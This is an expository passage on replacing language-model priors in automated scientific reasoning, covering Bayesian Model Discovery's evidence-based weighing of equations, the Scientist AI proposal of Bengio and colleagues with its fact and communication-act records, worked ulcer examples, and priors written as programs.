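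Correcting a prior also requires choosing what to correct it toward. Mixing in a flat prior brings back the problem of how to count theories, because splitting the bacterial theory into ten species raises its share of the flat part. When Gong and Castro Fernandez gave GPT-4o random strings as column names, it predicted a correlation of exactly zero in all 50 cases. Both that prediction and a flat prior from −1 to 1 seem neutral, but the flat prior makes a correlation near 0.9 as probable as one near zero.

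Whether a correction seems to work can also depend on the prior it is compared with. When Zou and Liu let the data determine the weight of misleading guesses, a quarter of the harm remained relative to one standard prior and none relative to a wider one. Schuster and colleagues state that no perfect ranking of sources by quality exists independent of context. Igoe and colleagues told their models to start from 50%, which was correct for a benchmark they had balanced. Giving the same instruction for newly proposed theories assumes that half of them are true.

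## Replacing a language-model prior

Tempering, mixing and the other corrections all start from the language model's own probabilities. A builder can instead calculate each theory's probability separately, and may still use the model to suggest theories.

### A numerical engine that does the weighing

This division of labor is older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam stored rival hypotheses as statements in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments itself and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. A language model adds a much wider range of hypotheses.

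Bayesian Model Discovery, which Yuh and colleagues released in October 2026, is the system that gives the same prior weight to every equation a language model proposes. For a drug that slows down an enzyme, one equation might describe a drug that competes with the molecule the enzyme acts on, and another a drug that attaches elsewhere on the enzyme. Each equation has unknown constants. A numerical program calculates the equation's evidence, which is the probability of the measurements averaged over the values its constants could take:

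evidence = ∫ P(constants) × P(data | constants) d(constants)

An equation's probability is its evidence divided by the total evidence of all the equations in the pool.

This average penalizes flexible theories without counting their words. Suppose an old drug heals half of all ulcers. A "same" theory says a new drug also heals exactly half. A "different" theory says it heals some unknown share, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely beforehand. Ten patients take the new drug.

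| Patients healed | Probability under "same" | Probability under "different" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7 to 1 for "same" |
| 8 | 4.4% | 9.1% | 2.1 to 1 for "different" |

The "different" theory can fit any result, so it spreads its probability over all eleven possible counts. A result of five healed patients therefore favors the "same" theory, even though the "different" theory also allows a healing rate of 50%.

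A prior over the constants remains, and it affects the result. If the "different" theory allowed only healing rates from 50% to 100%, eight healed patients would favor it by 4 to 1 instead of 2.1 to 1. Yuh and colleagues set these priors by fixed rules, such as giving a positive constant a prior with 95% of its weight between about 0.14 and 7. With such a rule, the evidence for an equation would depend on whether someone measured in meters or millimeters, unless the data were rescaled first.

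After scoring the equations, the program picks the next experiment by how much it expects to learn about the equations and their constants together. It also sends the scores and the pattern of the remaining errors back to the language model, which proposes more equations. Equal starting weights help the program choose experiments, because a decisive test between two theories is expected to yield far more information when neither starts 1,000 to 1 behind.

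### How well the separation works

Yuh and colleagues tested the system on four sets of simulated problems, covering enzymes, ecological and statistical processes, forces, and altered physical laws. The system had the lowest final prediction error on all four. The main rival never recovered the exact equation on three of the sets. On the altered laws, it often chose a broader equation that contained the true one as a special case. It fitted its equations by regression and did not use the Bayesian evidence, so it probably lacked the penalty for flexibility.

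A separate experiment tested only how each method weighs candidate equations. The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, proposed 11 equations for each problem, and the researchers added the true one. Every method then had the same 12 candidates and the same 20 measurements.

| Method | Prediction error | Chose the true equation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model predicts directly | 1.00 | not applicable |
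| Language model picks an equation and its constants | 0.61 | 79% |
| Language model picks an equation, program fits it | 0.37 | 79% |
| Program picks and fits | 0.21 | 85% |

The program chose the true equation more often overall, but the results varied widely by type of problem. It was right far more often for the ecological and statistical problems (63% against 18.5%) and for forces (83% against 50%), slightly less often for enzymes (97% against 99%), and clearly less often for the altered physical laws (79% against 90%). The fixed rules for constants could be one cause of the losses, since they lower the evidence for a true equation whose constants are unusually large or small.

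Yuh and colleagues also hid the task description and variable names on three of the four benchmarks. This makes it hard for the language model to recall a published answer, so double counting is unlikely to explain the results. It also means the experiments provide little evidence about what a model's scientific knowledge would add.

Giving every equation equal weight doesn't remove all the bias from the training text, because the language model still generates the list. If it proposes nine different equations linking stress to ulcers and one linking bacteria to ulcers, the stress theory starts about three bits ahead. A builder can avoid this by dividing the prior equally between the two causes and then among the equations for each cause, but someone has to recognize which equations share a cause.

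The method also needs theories that assign probabilities to data. An equation does this once its constants and the measurement noise are specified, but "Bacteria cause ulcers" does not. If the language model supplies the missing likelihoods, its errors again affect the result.

### The Scientist AI prior

Bengio and colleagues want a prior that covers any claim that can be put in a sentence. Their Scientist AI would estimate the probability of statements and have no goals, which they consider safer than an AI trained to imitate people and win their approval. Their argument that it would be accurate and safe depends on it approximating a Bayesian posterior, so they specify the prior and the data more carefully than most builders do.

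In this design, a probability belongs to an event and not to a description of it. Every valid statement has a yes-or-no variable for whether it is true. The theories are causal models, which specify what each variable depends on and how, with some random noise. The probability of a statement is an average over these models:

P(statement | data) = Σ_W P(W | data) × P(statement | W, data)

where W is a causal model. The prior on W favors short descriptions, and its simplest version is the description-length prior:

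P(W) ∝ 2^(−length of W in bits)

So the length penalty applies to the causal model, not to the statement. In an earlier example, a caution about painkillers lowered the text's probability by 16 bits. Here, the caution would change the probability only by changing which causal models make the statement true.

A preparation step would also rewrite every source before training and mark each record as either a fact or a communication act. Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements. Nearly everything else is a communication act, recorded with its source, place of publication and date. For instance, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would go into the data only as something the society wrote in 2025.

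Whenever a source asserts a claim, the system must treat the claim's truth as a hidden variable and estimate its probability. A second network, the Explainer, proposes other hidden statements that might account for the record, such as the author's motives or a source the author copied. The predictor then estimates how probable these statements are. Bayesian Model Discovery also separates proposing hypotheses from weighing them, but its hypotheses are equations rather than sentences.

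Bengio and colleagues would not start the predictor from a pretrained language model, because it would keep tendencies it learned from predicting raw text, such as giving popular claims a high probability. They argue that the new training data would lose nothing compared with raw text, since a good predictor of who wrote what could in principle still predict the next word. The predictor would then treat the probability of a text as a fact about authors, to be predicted like any other.

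### A hundred textbooks on ulcers

Suppose 100 textbooks all say that stress and acid cause ulcers (theory A), and none mentions bacteria (theory B). Under this scheme, the data contain 100 communication acts that the system needs to explain, and there are at least two possible explanations.

In the first causal model, each author checked the evidence independently and had a 60% chance of getting the answer right. In the second, an early author had a 60% chance of being right, and each later author followed the tradition with a probability of 99%. Suppose the second model needs 20 more bits to describe because the tradition is an extra mechanism, and that theories A and B are equally long. The table adds up the bits that each combination of theory and causal model loses. All the figures are invented.

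| Theory and explanation of the textbooks | Extra length | Improbability of the 100 claims | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, every author checked | 0 | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| B, every author checked | 0 | 132.2 | 132.2 |
| A, authors followed a tradition | 20 | 2.2 | 22.2 |
| B, authors followed a tradition | 20 | 2.8 | 22.8 |

The evidence favors tradition by more than 50 bits, because authors who are right only 60% of the time would almost never agree 100 times in a row. Once the system accepts that explanation, the textbooks favor theory A by only 0.6 bits, or 1.5 to 1. Three studies that each favor theory B by 4 to 1 then bring the odds to about 43 to 1 for B. If the system considered only the first explanation, the textbooks would favor A by 58 bits, and it would take 30 such studies to make B more probable.

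A third explanation is that every author checked and was right 99% of the time. Theory A would then need only 1.5 bits to account for the 100 claims, with no extra mechanism. That is about 21 bits fewer than the tradition needs, and it makes theory A almost certain. Unanimous textbooks can come from careful authors or from copying, and we can't tell which from the number of textbooks.

Suppose direct measurements have settled 25 other claims from the same textbooks, and ten were wrong. That record is about 42 bits less probable if the authors are right 99% of the time than if they are right 60% of the time, so the tradition is again more probable. The main advantage of keeping the source with the claim is that the system can learn the source's reliability from settled cases, whereas textual prevalence counts every page equally.

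### Where the scheme is weak

All this assumes that someone has already turned the sources into the right kind of records. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for that step but provide no finished algorithm. They say that doubtful records should default to communication acts.

The opposite error, filing a theory as a fact, would be serious. The framework treats every recorded fact as true, so the misfiled theory would have probability 1, and Bayes' rule could never lower it. One of the framework's examples of a verified fact is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which is a conclusion from many observations, not a direct measurement. An astronomer preparing the data in 1500 could have recorded as a fact that the Sun orbits the Earth, and a doctor in 1970 might have done the same with theory A.

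Published measurements are hard to classify. Strictly, a paper's report that 18 of 20 ulcer patients carried a bacterium is a claim by its authors. The system can consider fraud or unpublished negative results only if it records the report as a communication act, but then very little of the medical literature counts as fact.

Text habits could also return through the Explainer. The design requires it to propose that each claim is true, but it has to come up with alternatives such as "the authors copied each other" by itself. In the example above, the bacterial theory stays 58 bits behind if the Explainer never proposes copying. In its 2025 plan, the group suggested giving the system all the theories that scientists have already proposed, so that it would at least not overlook a published one.

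The same plan had a short-term stage that would fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate risks. Only the long-term stage would train a predictor from scratch. Any system from the short-term stage would start with a language model's probabilities, and the researchers would have to show how much of that prior the fine-tuning had removed.

A theory's length also depends on the language used to write down causal models. A program in one general-purpose programming language can run in another if someone adds a translator, so the lengths of a theory in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. This limit is of little use for ulcers, because a 1,000-bit translator would allow a difference of up to 1,000 bits, and the three ulcer studies provide only six bits of evidence.

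This is less of a problem for a causal model of the whole world than for a model of ulcers alone. Suppose defining "bacterium" takes 300 bits. In a model that covers only ulcers, theory B has to include all 300. A model that also explains tuberculosis and food poisoning already contains the definition, so theory B adds only the bits for the link to ulcers. A theory that needs a new concept with no other uses still has to include the concept's full definition.

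### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues discuss several objections, including that text outside mathematics consists mostly of claims, so the predictor might never learn to treat "X is true" differently from "people say X". They reply that the compulsory truth variable gives the predictor practice in every subject. They also argue that the predictor will tend to favor factual explanations because one fact can compactly explain what many authors wrote in many languages.

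A tradition is compact too, as the textbook example shows. In Krestnikov's experiments, small models learned one consistent false rule about as readily as the correct mathematics, which also suggests that compactness doesn't always favor the truth. Those models were ordinary text predictors with no separate record of measurements, so the experiments don't test this design. Bengio and colleagues themselves say the premise that factual explanations dominate needs testing.

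Some critics of the 2025 plan object that nobody can learn causes from passive data. If patients with ulcers often carry a bacterium, the bacterium may cause ulcers, or ulcers may help the bacterium grow. The 2026 design partly addresses this by excluding causal models in which an effect comes before its cause, and by allowing data from past experiments, such as trials that assign antibiotics at random. The surrounding software or human scientists could also run new experiments, as long as the predictor's training never rewards it for what happens as a result. Where no experiment exists, the predictor still has to rely on the prior to choose between the two directions.

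Some sentences have no truth value, which raises the question of what the hidden variables refer to. For a sentence like "Red is the best color", the preparation step records that a particular person said it. Bengio and colleagues claim accuracy only for statements that are definitely true or false, which include most scientific theories.

The main practical objection is that nobody can calculate the exact posterior over all causal models. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Short of that limit, they rely on safety margins and on having the system withhold answers when it is too uncertain. They don't estimate how much computing power a useful version would need.

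### What researchers have tried

The 2026 paper contains proofs, arguments and proposals for tests, but no experiments. One proposed test presents the predictor with the same claim as a fact and as something someone said, to see whether it distinguishes the two. Others check whether its probabilities stay consistent when a claim is paraphrased or translated, and whether it gives contradictory claims compatible probabilities. Bengio and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning a pretrained language model on the new kind of data and comparing it with ordinary models. As a first experiment, this would take much less compute than training from scratch.

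Researchers have trained neural networks to generate causal models roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, but only for narrow subjects where theories have short descriptions. Bayesian Model Discovery gives better evidence that separate weighing helps, though its theories are equations for simulated experiments. Neither line of work tests the step that matters most for ulcers, which is converting a large, messy literature into communication acts and inferring from them which claims are true.

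### Priors written as programs

A builder can also leave human text out of the prior by writing a program that generates artificial worlds and training a network on data from them. The program defines the prior, because the kinds of world it generates more often get more weight. The network learns to infer which kind of world produced its input data. Researchers first did this for tables of numbers, with models called Prior-Fitted Networks.

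Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, extended the method to sequences. Their program draws a random causal model with a few dozen hidden variables, runs it forward to produce a string of symbols, and then draws a new one. They trained a network with 300 million parameters on 150 billion of these symbols and no real language. They then tested it on Wikipedia articles in six languages without further training. Its prediction loss fell from 8 bits per byte, the level of blind guessing, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes.

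Popularity, slant and repeated myths can hardly affect such a prior. The one small exception is that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose their training settings by how well the network transferred to real language. Anyone can also read the program to see its assumptions. The drawback is that the network starts with no knowledge of stomachs, stress or bacteria. It could help decide which of two measured quantities influences the other, but someone would have to think of measuring the bacteria.
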